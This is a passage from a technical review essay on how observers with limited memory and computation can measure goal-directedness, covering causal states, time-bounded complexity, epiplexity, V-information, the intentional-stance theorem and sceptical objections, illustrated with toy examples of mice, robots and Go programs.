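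The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the length of the record, but in the worst case it also grows as *k* to the power of twice the history length plus one. For 24 symbols and histories of two steps, that is about 8 million operations, and each further step multiplies it by 576. The observer does this computation to find the model, before making any predictions. CSSR handles only processes without inputs, though Shalizi and Shalizi expected that others could adapt it to systems with inputs. Neural networks offer another way to find approximate states.

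Some processes have infinitely many causal states, so no finite reconstruction of them is exact. This can happen even in a system with only three internal states, if its outputs never fully reveal which one it is in. Each past then leaves the observer with slightly different odds over the three, and if different odds give different predictions, each set of odds is a separate causal state. CSSR considers finitely many histories, so it can return only finitely many states. An observer limited to finitely many states has to decide which differences between pasts to ignore.

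### Observers with too little memory

The definition of causal states puts accuracy strictly before economy. As *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* explains, finding them amounts to maximising the information that the states carry about the future and only then minimising the information they keep about the past. An observer with limited memory may prefer to trade one against the other. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison study this trade in *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007), using an algorithm that follows the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing data while keeping what is relevant to some target. The observer chooses states *R* to maximise

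**I(R; future) − λ · I(R; past)**

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The number λ sets how many bits of prediction a bit of memory has to earn. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the causal states. At larger values the observer merges pasts whose futures are similar but not identical, which gives lossy causal states.

Suppose an animal has four equally common causal states, in which it goes to its food bowl in the next minute with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 or 0.1. To predict only the next minute, an observer could keep all four states, merge them into two pairs, or keep none:

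| States kept | Memory | Log loss per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 2 bits | 0.595 bits |
| Two | 1 bit | 0.610 bits |
| One | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The first bit of memory improves each prediction by 0.39 bits, and the second by only 0.014. Among these three options, an observer with λ between those values keeps two states, and would naturally call them "hungry" and "not hungry". Everyday talk of wants could be a lossy description that similarly drops distinctions that barely improve prediction. But the method makes no use of wants and would produce the same two groups for a vending machine with the same probabilities, so the fact that a psychological word fits a group is no evidence of a goal.

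Shortening the horizon also reduces the information an observer needs at any one moment, but keeping short-range predictions up to date can take as much memory as predicting the whole future. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* notes that, for any fixed number of steps ahead, the states that group pasts by their predictions over just those steps are optimal. A smoke alarm that chirps once every 60 seconds has 60 causal states, or 5.9 bits. An observer who cares only about the next ten seconds can merge the 50 states in which no chirp is due, and then needs 1.2 bits on average to record the state. But the observer can't tell from the merged state when the ten-second countdown should begin, and so still has to count the seconds or look back at the record.

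Crutchfield considered observers with limited resources in *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994). His observer starts with a simple class of models and uses larger models from that class as it demands more accuracy. If the models keep growing until they exhaust its resources, the observer looks for a regularity in how they grow and moves to a more powerful class that can express that regularity in a finite model.

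The Even Process illustrates such a move. Models that predict from a list of recent strings need ever more strings as the histories get longer, because they have to treat 01, 0111 and 011111 as separate cases. In Shalizi and Shalizi's simulations, CSSR avoids this by grouping many strings into one state, and two states are enough. A goal might play a similar role on a larger scale. A table of moves for a maze grows with every added room, and an observer running out of memory could replace it with a destination and a planner. This would take more computation, because the planner has to work out moves that the table would have stored.

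### Predictive agents and the intentional stance

In *Agentic Information Theory*, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) bring agents into this literature more explicitly, as predictors. They study "cognitive agents" that watch an environment and interpret it with an internal model, ideally the environment's own epsilon-machine. They call the information that such an agent gets from an observation inherent if the agent uses the epsilon-machine and knows the current causal state, and subjective if it uses some other model. The same event can therefore surprise two agents to different degrees, for example when only one of them uses the epsilon-machine.

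They also define how much an observation means to an agent, as −log₂ of the probability of the state it puts the agent's model in. An observation that leads to a state with probability 2/3 has 0.58 bits of meaning, and one that leads to a state with probability 1/3 has 1.58 bits. An observation that the model rules out returns the agent to its starting state of ignorance and has no meaning. The measure thus depends on the agent's model, even when the environment has a unique best model.

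These agents observe a stationary environment but do not act on it, and their models are fixed. Crutchfield and Jurgens leave aside how an agent obtains its model. They give the agent no utility function, so their theory describes the observer in a predictive measure of goal-directedness rather than the system the observer is judging.

Earlier in 2025, McGregor, timorl and Virgo wrote in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that, as far as they knew, nobody in computational mechanics had considered the intentional stance. Crutchfield and Jurgens's paper does not change this, because it is about how agents predict, not when to attribute goals to them. Shalizi and Crutchfield discussed Dennett in 1999, but for his account of patterns. They credit him with making predictors that tolerate error central to the idea of a pattern, but they object that he takes an exact predictor of a single configuration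 and adds noise to it, whereas they would start from probabilities over many sequences.

McGregor and colleagues also use transducers but do not assume stationarity, so their framework suits systems that learn or that stop after reaching a goal. They also face the vacuity problem, because every deterministic policy, including the thermostat's, is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and environment. Their framework does not yet rank these goal-based descriptions by usefulness, and they suspect that bounded rationality may offer a way to do so.

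## Information measures for observers with limited time

An epsilon-machine predicts a process as well as any model can, but an observer needs enough computation to find it and run it. For example, a pseudorandom generator calculates a long string of bits from a short random string, called a seed. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, keep the one that reproduces the bits so far, and predict all the rest. If the generator is good, an observer with an ordinary computer can't do noticeably better than guess. With a 256-bit seed, the process may have as many as 2^256 causal states, but the second observer can't reliably tell it from tosses of a fair coin, a process with only one causal state.

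Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat information as a property of data relative to an observer with limited computation. The source of the data, the time limit and the machine that runs the programs together determine the amount of information, so it is not arbitrary.

### Charging for running time

The simplest way to adapt Kolmogorov complexity is to add a time limit. Time-bounded complexity, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a version that needs no fixed limit, which Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define as

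**Kt(x) = min over programs p of [ length of p + log₂(running time of p) ]**

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit, much as in Kosoy's measure of complexity. Suppose a record of a chess player's moves takes 1,000 bits to write out, and that only three programs reproduce it (the numbers are invented):

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂(steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the moves | 1,010 | 2^10 | 1,020 |
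| Search a few moves ahead for a win | 200 | 2^40 | 240 |
| Search every line of play to the end | 150 | 2^100 | 250 |

The record's Kolmogorov complexity is 150 bits, because the full search is the shortest program that produces it. With a limit of 2^50 steps the complexity is 200 bits, and with a limit of 2^20 steps it is 1,010 bits, because only the program that lists the record outright runs within that limit. Kt is 240 bits. An observer therefore needs enough time to see a player trying to win rather than a nearly patternless list.

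A prior can include the same charge. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior gives low probability to strings that take long to compute. *The New AI* states the postulate behind it: all the strings that no method can compute within time t have a total probability at most inversely proportional to t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare this prior with a variant based directly on Kt. Apart from constant factors, each program that outputs the string contributes

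- 2^(−2 × length) / running time in Schmidhuber's prior
- 2^(−length) / running time in the Kt variant

In the chess example, the Kt variant gives the limited search about 1,000 times the weight of the full search. Schmidhuber's prior gives the full search about a trillion times the weight of the limited one, because it penalizes length twice. A preference for fast programs can therefore lead to different explanations, depending on how many bits of length count the same as a given amount of time.

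Filan and colleagues prove that the Kt variant makes only a logarithmic number of errors when predicting any deterministic sequence that some program computes in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. But no polynomial-time algorithm can calculate the prior. An observer who used a speed prior for devices, as Orseau and colleagues suggested, would therefore need far more time than any device the prior favours.

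### Information that a predictor can use

Kt describes a single string. An observer of behaviour usually wants to know how much one thing, such as a letter or a goal, helps to predict another. Shannon's mutual information answers this for an observer with unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that observer with a predictive family V, the set of predictors the observer may use. The V-entropy of Y is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves. Predictive V-information is the reduction in this loss when the observer also receives X:

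**I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)**

The family must let the observer ignore X, so the result is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to attack or wait, and an intercepted letter contains strong hints about which. The observer's predictors can read English but cannot break the cipher. The V-entropy of the plan is 1 bit without the letter and about 1 bit with the encrypted letter, so the V-information is close to zero. Once the letter is decrypted, the best predictor gives the true plan a probability of 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth. The average loss falls to 0.47 bits, so the V-information rises to 0.53 bits.

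Decryption has put the information into a form the observer's predictors can use, but it has added no information in Shannon's sense. The encrypted letter already determined the plain one, and no calculation on X can increase its mutual information with Y (the data processing inequality). If V had included a fast enough way to break the cipher, decrypting the letter in advance would not have helped the observer.

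Two real observers can differ in the same way. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied more than six million Etsy product listings. They measured how much a language model could learn from a listing's text about whether an AI agent would select the product. The model could learn 0.143 bits more from listings from after ChatGPT's release. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information that people could use.

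V-information also depends on direction. One-way functions, used in cryptography, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If h is such a function and V contains all polynomial-time predictors, X reveals almost everything about h(X), while h(X) may reveal almost nothing usable about X. Similarly, knowing an agent's goal might help an observer predict its moves even if the observer could never work out the goal from the moves.

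### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

V-information measures only how well the observer predicts. Finzi and colleagues also count the length of the model, as in a two-part code. They consider every program that can calculate the probability of any possible data set, and draw samples from the same distribution, within T steps. From these they choose the program P* that minimises

**length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(data))**

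The length of P* is the epiplexity of the source, which measures how much structure the observer can extract. The average log loss under P*, taken over the data sets the source may produce, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much remains unpredictable to the observer.

For example, suppose a cleaning robot makes 5,000 moves in a run and has four options each time. The observer has a limit of 10^9 steps and five candidate models, again with invented numbers:

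| Model | Length | Steps | Average log loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All moves equally likely | 50 | 10^4 | 10,000 | 10,050 |
| Straight on until something is in the way | 300 | 10^5 | 7,000 | 7,300 |
| Usual moves in 200 situations | 2,000 | 10^6 | 4,500 | 6,500 |
| Usual moves in 1,000 situations | 8,000 | 10^6 | 3,900 | 11,900 |
| Simulation of the robot's software | 1,200 | 10^15 | 1,000 | 2,200 |

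The simulation has the lowest total but takes too long. Of the other models, the table of 200 situations has the lowest. The larger table needs another 6,000 bits and saves only 600. The robot's epiplexity is therefore 2,000 bits for this observer, and its time-bounded entropy is 4,500 bits. More time cannot raise the lowest total, because every model that fits within a smaller time limit also fits within a larger one.

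Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since no model improves on the very short one that treats all strings as equally likely. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule based on each cell's own state and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly learned to predict rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, which gave high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produced a mixture, and the networks kept improving as they trained. All three rules are equally short, and an observer with time to apply them 48 times would predict every cell. The differences come from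 how well a network can predict without applying the rule that many times.

The order of the data can also affect these measures. In another experiment, networks learned from chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. The final position can be found from the moves by a simple calculation, but working backwards is much harder. With enough training, the position-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, although both formats contain the same Shannon information.

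### Almost pure noise from a short seed

The pseudorandom generator is the clearest case of randomness that depends on the observer. Let a generator turn a random seed of k bits into n bits, where n is at most some fixed power of k. Its security means that no polynomial-time test can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses with an advantage of more than ε, a number that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time,

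**n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c**

**epiplexity ≤ c + nε**

where c is a constant. The outputs therefore look like almost pure noise.

The proof turns any good predictor into a test, which a string passes if a fast model gives it at least 2^t times the probability that coin tosses would. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, so a string of coin tosses passes with probability at most 2^−t. The generator's outputs can't pass much more often, because the test would then distinguish them from coin tosses. Adding up these limits for every t shows that no fast model saves more than a bit or two on average, apart from the small term nε. The model that treats all strings as equally likely already has a total of only n + c bits, and nearly all of that is entropy, which leaves almost nothing for structure.

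Yet each output has a short, fast program. If the generator's code takes 3,000 bits and the seed 256, a program of about 3,256 bits prints an output of a million bits. K^t and Kt are therefore low for every output, while the time-bounded entropy of the source is close to a million bits. These results are consistent because the program for one output contains its seed, whereas the model in the theorem has to predict outputs from all seeds. Averaging over 2^256 seeds would give much better predictions but take too long. If the observer could choose a model after seeing the string, it could choose the program with that string's seed built in, and the entropy would fall to about zero.

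Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do. Liu and Pass (2020) prove in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if, for some constant c, every efficient algorithm for computing time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t, fails on at least 1/n^c of the strings of length n. The theorem about generators thus assumes, in effect, that compressibility within a time limit is hard to measure.

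The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 leaves open whether generators exist. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables, n. Such a running time can still grow faster than any polynomial, as 2^√n does, and the theorem only needs generators to be secure against polynomial-time observers. OpenAI also refuted the hypothesis, but its algorithm is no practical threat to a generator. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

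### Running a model and finding it

An observer who wants to use a short, fast program first has to find it. The observer can easily check whether a proposed program of at most s bits prints a given record within t steps by running it for t steps. But if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every record whether such a program exists, as Goldberg and colleagues explain. For Kt, even checking a single candidate can be slow, because the program may need exponential time to run, as *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) notes.

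Finding a program by exhaustive search can take far longer than running it. The algorithm behind Schmidhuber's prior works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of length ℓ, up to i bits, for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. It therefore first completes a program when the phase number reaches the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. In the chess example, the limited search takes 2^40 steps to run, about a trillion, but the algorithm would find it only in phase 240, after at least 2^240 steps. Kt is thus roughly the logarithm of the time this algorithm takes to find a program, even though the only time in its definition is the time to run one.

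| Measure | Charge for running | Charge for finding |
|---|---|---|
| K^t | Limit of t steps | None |
| Kt | One bit per doubling of time | None directly |
| Speed priors | Weight divided by running time | None |
| V-information | Set by the predictive family | None |
| Epiplexity, by definition | Limit on calculating probabilities and sampling | None |
| Epiplexity, in network estimates | Shares one limit with training | The final training run |

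Finzi and colleagues criticise V-entropy for ignoring the time it takes to find a model, and present their own approach as a single limit on both training and use. But their formal definition limits only how long the chosen program runs, so training counts only if the program stores a recipe for training a network and has to carry it out before making predictions. Their estimates from loss curves work this way. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and using it on M tokens takes about 2NM. If N is 100 million and D and M are both a billion, training takes 6 × 10^17 operations and use takes 2 × 10^17. The limit does not cover the trial runs needed to choose the network's size and training settings.

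V-information has a similar problem in practice. Its definition uses the best predictor in the family, but Frey and Ethayarajh point out that training a large language model isn't guaranteed to find it. A weak result may mean that the information isn't usable, or only that nobody has found the predictor that uses it.

### Supplying the goal

None of these works defines goal-directedness. The measure that follows is a construction from their tools, not a published proposal. Let L_T be the lowest total code length within the time limit, which is epiplexity plus time-bounded entropy. The observer compares L_T with and without the goal as an extra input:

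**saving(T) = L_T(actions | situation) − L_T(actions | situation, goal)**

The definition of epiplexity allows such extra inputs. So does conditional V-information, which leaves out model length. It measures how much one input reduces the loss of an observer who already has another, so the two inputs could be the goal and the situation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses it to compare neural networks.

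Consider a courier robot that always takes the shortest route to one of 1,000 equally likely addresses. It passes ten junctions with four exits each, and the exits it takes show no simple pattern. Each observer has a map and a time limit for each delivery. Their log losses per delivery, in bits, are:

| Routes the observer has time to plan | Without the address | With the address | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
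| None | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| One | about 20 | 0 | about 20 |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An observer who can plan every route rules out addresses as the robot turns, so the whole journey carries only 10 bits of surprise, enough to identify one address in 1,000. An observer who can plan only one route has no time to rule out addresses, but can use an address immediately if given one. For this observer, a 10-bit address removes about 20 bits of surprise. An observer who can't plan gets no use from the address, even though it determines the route, because they can't do the necessary calculation, like someone who has an encrypted letter but can't decrypt it.

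Model length can change the comparison. The second observer could store all 1,000 routes in a table of 20,000 bits and check which ones match the robot's turns so far. When the observer doesn't have the address, this cuts its loss from 20 bits to 10 per delivery, so the total reduction equals the table's length after 2,000 deliveries. But making the table requires planning all 1,000 routes, and a measure that counts only the computation used to run the model omits that work.

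The construction has a serious weakness when the goal never changes. If the robot always goes to the same address, the observer can write that address into the model, and supplying the address separately then saves at most the length of its description plus a small constant. Similarly, if a Go program always plays to win, the description "win" is too short to save much, however strong the program is and whatever the observer's time limit. As with any unrestricted baseline, the best program may already contain the goal and a planner.

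One solution is to restrict the observer without the goal to mechanistic models. Another is to count the computation used to find the model towards the budget, so that this observer has to discover the goal from the behaviour. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, describes a similar case. A learner that sees only the prices from a market simulator has to discover their structure within its own budget. If it receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can fall sharply.

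A large saving doesn't show that the supplied string is a goal either. Suppose a patrol robot chooses its turns with a pseudorandom generator. The seed saves an observer almost all the bits in a long patrol, but the robot doesn't pursue it. Someone could turn the seed into a utility function that rewards only the route it generates. Unlike the similar function for coin tosses, this one is short and quick to evaluate, so a penalty for length would not exclude it.

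A fairer comparison would give a mechanistic model a string of the same length as the goal. For the patrol robot, the seed would then help the mechanistic model just as much, so the goal's advantage would disappear. For the courier, the mechanistic model could use 10 bits to look up the route in the table, but it would still need the 20,000-bit table. If the route planner takes 1,000 bits, the goal-based model would keep a 19,000-bit advantage over a long record.

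## The view that these measures describe the model, not the system

Each of the predictive measures requires an observer to choose something in advance, such as the candidate goals, the baseline or the variables to record. Sceptics conclude that a high score measures how well the observer's model fits but does not establish that the system has a goal. Their best mathematical argument is a theorem about which systems an observer can describe as perfectly rational agents.

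### A goal for every deterministic policy

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) connects a policy to an imagined environment. At each step the policy produces an action while the environment produces a sensor reading, and each then receives the other's output. The environment also produces a signal of success or no success, which the agent never sees. The paper assumes that the agent aims to maximise the probability of at least one success. The imagined environment represents both the goal and the beliefs that the observer attributes to the agent, so it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

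If success is impossible whatever the agent does, every policy is optimal, so optimality alone is a very weak requirement. McGregor and colleagues also consider the stricter requirement that the policy is the only optimal one for the environment. An observer who knew the goal and beliefs could then work out exactly what the system would do. They prove that a policy meets this requirement for some environment if and only if it is deterministic.

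For any deterministic policy, the first half of the proof constructs an environment to test it. Each step has a 3/4 chance of success as long as every earlier action matched the policy. After one wrong action, success is impossible. The sensor readings are random, so the environment tests the policy's response to every possible sequence of readings.

A system that follows the policy goes *n* steps without success with probability (1/4)^*n*, so it is certain to succeed eventually. If a system follows the policy for two steps but always takes a wrong action at the third, there is a 1/64 chance that it has not succeeded by then, in which case it never will. Any other departure also leaves some chance of failure, so only the original policy is optimal. The same holds for any success rate strictly between 0 and 1. If the rate were 1, the system would succeed at once and could then do anything,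 so many policies would be optimal.

The other half concerns random policies, which are weighted mixtures of other policies. A random policy's chance of success is the weighted average of those policies' chances. At least one policy in the mixture does no worse than the average, so the random policy can't be the only optimal one. For example, a mouse that tosses a coin to choose between left and right can't do better than both the mouse that always goes left and the mouse that always goes right.

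### What the theorem rules out

If an agent is a system whose behaviour is optimal for some goal, a clock qualifies as easily as a Go program does. This definition doesn't help an observer pick out agents, even one who knows how a system would respond to every possible input. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor and colleagues describe this result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". They see it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' method, and doubt that observers can distinguish agents from non-agents by testing their behaviour, even in principle.

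The theorem is a weaker objection to a method that compares the lengths of descriptions. The testing environment checks every action against the policy, so it has to contain the policy, and attributing this goal is no shorter than stating the policy directly. The theorem refutes a yes-or-no test based on optimality, but a goal that shortens the description can still be informative. The sceptic can reply that the result now depends entirely on how the observer measures length.

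McGregor and colleagues doubt that it is ever useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that any other behaviour means failure. They suspect that bounded rationality may separate good attributions from trivial ones, and they represent it by limiting the class of policies from which the optimal one is chosen.

One example is an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. The driver wants to leave at the second exit but has no memory. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the chance of success is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2. The only optimal policy without memory is therefore random, a fair coin toss at each exit. A driver with memory would count the exits.

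Limiting the class of policies changes which behaviour a goal can explain, but it can't remove the trivial attributions. A policy that does better than all others in its testing environment also does better there than the others in any smaller class that contains it. Requiring the attributed beliefs to change rationally over time doesn't remove them either. After each correct action, the testing environment becomes a testing environment for the rest of the policy, so the beliefs remain consistent.

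Limiting the beliefs would be more effective. The testing environment must track everything the policy tracks, so requiring beliefs to be simpler than the behaviour they explain would exclude that environment. Kosoy's later definition has a similar effect because it subtracts the length of the goal and beliefs from the score.

### A mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. In one of their examples, a mouse may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none, so wandering randomly is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They conclude that the behavioural definition, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

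MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, gives the opposite result. It is zero for any target the system can't influence, so even a mouse that always goes left scores zero for the missing cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard discuss this result in a footnote. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed towards it at all, since MEG measures an improvement in prediction and here there is none. The example is a good objection to a test based on optimality, because every policy in the empty grid passes such a test.

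A score of zero can still be misleading. Suppose the cheese was always on the left until yesterday, and the mouse still goes left. Most people would say it is looking for cheese, but MEG uses utilities from the real grid, where going left achieves nothing. If the observer used a grid that matched the mouse's outdated beliefs, the score would be 0.69 nats. But an observer who can attribute any beliefs to the mouse can also attribute McGregor and colleagues' testing environment to it, so this correction needs a penalty for contrived beliefs.

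### Grain, variables and other agents

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger. They describe the general problem as distinguishing a goal with *n* conditions from one with *n* + 1.

Experiments can answer some of these questions. Suppose a mouse has only encountered yellow cheese and always goes to it. The goals "cheese" and "yellow cheese" then both score 0.69 nats. If the experimenter uses white cheese in half the trials and the mouse still always goes to the cheese, "cheese" keeps its score, but "yellow cheese" doesn't help predict the mouse's choice in those trials, so its average falls to 0.35 nats. Some possibilities will always remain untested, such as the mouse wanting cheese only before next Christmas. But goals that make the same predictions in every test get the same score, so the uncertainty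 is more about which goal the mouse has than about how goal-directed it is.

The choice of variables can change the score. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse that always goes left scores zero if the only target variable is whether it ends up in the hole. The same behaviour scores 0.69 nats if the variable also records the side from which the mouse fell in, because a utility function can then favour the left. MacDermott and colleagues accept this dependence and treat a score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness.

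The third problem is that MEG treats everything except the system as a fixed environment. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that both smell the cheese and watch each other. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer may depend on what the first mouse expects the second to think, and so on. The causal graphs that MEG uses can't contain such loops, and the game-theoretic methods that can handle them require work that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

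An observer can sometimes avoid the loop by scoring one mouse at a time and treating the other's policy as part of the environment. This works if the other mouse's policy is known and stable, but not if both mice keep learning from each other. The observer also has to decide how many levels of reasoning to model, but Rajcic and Søgaard cite evidence that people rarely go beyond two or three, so a fairly shallow model may often be enough. This objection is mainly about how much computation the observer needs, which is a reason to state the observer's budget.

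What we find by looking inside a system also depends on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify the task from each network's raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks do not encode goals directly. That conclusion seems too strong, because the weights determine everything a network does. An observer could run each network on examples from both tasks and see which it had learned, so the weights contained the information even though this classifier could not use it.

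### From compression to reality

Dennett's criterion for real patterns offers a possible reply to the sceptics, because whether a description compresses some data is a mathematical fact. Data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern. Dennett notes that high-level models, such as those that mention beliefs and desires, are much simpler than low-level ones, so he treats them as compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behaviour and infers that they depend on patterns in it. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues that the practice of data science complicates this interpretation and undermines the traditional justification for real patterns.

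A simple model of a system need not be a compressed version of it. For example, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of a Go program than a record of every voltage in the computer, but nobody could reconstruct the voltages from it. The goal does help to compress a record of the program's moves, but someone first had to choose the moves as the data. A saving of 100 bits is therefore evidence of a pattern in that record, and we need a further argument to conclude that something in the machine corresponds to the goal.

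Millhouse has proposed another criterion, based on how complicated an interpretation has to be for a physical system to count as having a pattern. If translating physical states into the pattern requires a very long program, most of the structure probably comes from the translation. The criterion penalizes contrived goals much as a penalty on description length does, but it applies the penalty to the interpretation. The Santa Fe Institute presents it as a possible heuristic for scientists who study complex systems such as brains.

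McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, goes further and denies that compression can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any data set is the sum of any pattern and a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, describe the height of the sea as a smooth ellipsoid with large errors, or add the hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, or add tides and currents as well. The noise partly determines which pattern compresses a record best, so a change in the noise can make a different pattern the best one even if the structure that caused the original pattern is still there. McAllister concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to be real.

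The point about noise applies to goals. If a delivery robot moves from an empty building to a crowded one, people will push it off course, and knowing its destination will save an observer fewer bits per move, although its software is the same. An observer who wants to measure the software alone should not use the raw number of bits saved. But a predictive measure does not require that only one pattern be real. Two descriptions of the robot can both save bits, just as Jones's and Brown's methods both make money in Dennett's example.

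In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen (2024) responds to a similar complaint about patterns, that critics can invent perverse examples that satisfy the definition. Andersen replies that the bare definition isn't supposed to exclude them. By the same reasoning, even if every clock had a testing environment, that would be no reason to abandon goal-based descriptions. But observers would then need some other reason to prefer one goal-based description to another.

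### What the replies achieve

MacDermott and colleagues mention two ways to avoid trivial goals: penalising complex utility functions, and excluding the system's own actions from the targets. A third reply is to accept that the score is relative and state the observer. These replies work against different objections:

| Objection | Penalise complex goals | Exclude the system's actions | State the observer |
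|---|---|---|---|
| Every deterministic policy is optimal for some goal | Mostly works, if beliefs count too | Works if the targets don't reveal the actions | No help |
| Goals can have extra conditions | Favours fewer conditions | No help | Limits the candidate goals |
| The variables affect the score | No help | Adds another choice | Makes the choice explicit |
| Other agents make planning too hard | No help | No help | Limits the reasoning to what the observer can afford |
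| Compression does not prove that a goal is real | No help | No help | Avoids the claim |

A length penalty works well against goals that have to contain a long record of behaviour, but it is less effective when the behaviour is simple. The goal of always turning right is about as short as the rule "turn right", so it gains nothing over a mechanistic baseline but still predicts much better than chance. The penalty also depends on the language used to write the goals. In a language with a single symbol for "yellow cheese" but none for "cheese", a goal that specifies yellow cheese is shorter than one that specifies any cheese.

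Excluding actions from the utility function fails if something else records them. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 turns chosen by coin tosses and leaves tracks in the snow. The tracks are not actions, but a utility function that rewards exactly those tracks also rewards exactly those turns. The exclusion can also rule out real goals, such as a dancer's goal of performing the steps themselves. For a language model, it would exclude the text the model writes, which is often what the observer wants to understand.

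Specifying the observer is useful because it shows that some apparent disagreements are answers to different questions. In the black-hole example, one observer measures whether the mouse's choices predictably serve a preference about where it ends up, and the other measures whether they predictably serve a preference about which side it falls in from. But specifying the observer doesn't improve a bad measure. An observer with an unlimited class of utility functions and no length penalty will still find a goal in any deterministic system.

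### Whether relative means subjective

The score of a goal-based model can be objective even though it depends on choices about the observer. Speed is similar, since a car may be moving at 100 km/h relative to the road and 20 km/h relative to a lorry it is overtaking, and both figures are correct. Once the observer's data, baseline, goals, coding language and budget are fixed, they determine the shortest code length, whether or not anyone can find it.

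Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the measures describe a relation between a system and a modelling framework, but this doesn't make the measures subjective. A car's speed relative to the road is also a relation, and people can use it to predict what will happen in a crash. Their conclusion does rule out treating a score as a property the system has independently of any framework, but they accept that such scores can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear and use the scores in suitable settings.

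In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) explicitly use the language of physics. Their reference frame for agency contains four commitments: where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables determine whether it causes its own actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A person with a stick could be one system or two, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of doing so. Abel and colleagues argue that each commitment is arbitrary but haven't yet defined a frame mathematically.

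The comparison with velocity fails in one respect, because no general rule converts a goal-directedness score from one observer's budget to another's. If a lorry is moving at 80 km/h relative to the road, anyone can convert a car's speed between the two frames by adding or subtracting 80. Knowing the courier robot's delivery address, however, saved about 20 bits per delivery for an observer who could plan one route and 10 bits for one who could plan all 1,000, and nobody could calculate the second number from the first and the two budgets alone. Changing the programming language is a partial exception, because it changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant.

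Some quantities involving velocity are also the same in every frame. The car is faster than the lorry relative to the road, and only the lorry is moving relative to the car, but at everyday speeds the difference between their velocities is 20 km/h in every frame. Two observers may likewise disagree about whether a courier or a Go program is more goal-directed, but nobody has found a corresponding quantity on which they must agree. MEG is zero for every utility function of a target that the system can't influence, but this is a very limited kind of invariant.

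A goal-directedness score also requires more choices than a speed along a road, which only has to be stated relative to something. Researchers have to specify at least the variables, baseline, candidate goals, coding language, planner and budget, so someone who wants a particular result has many ways to get it. They could reduce this risk by fixing the observer before they look at the behaviour, and by reporting how much the score changes for similar observers.

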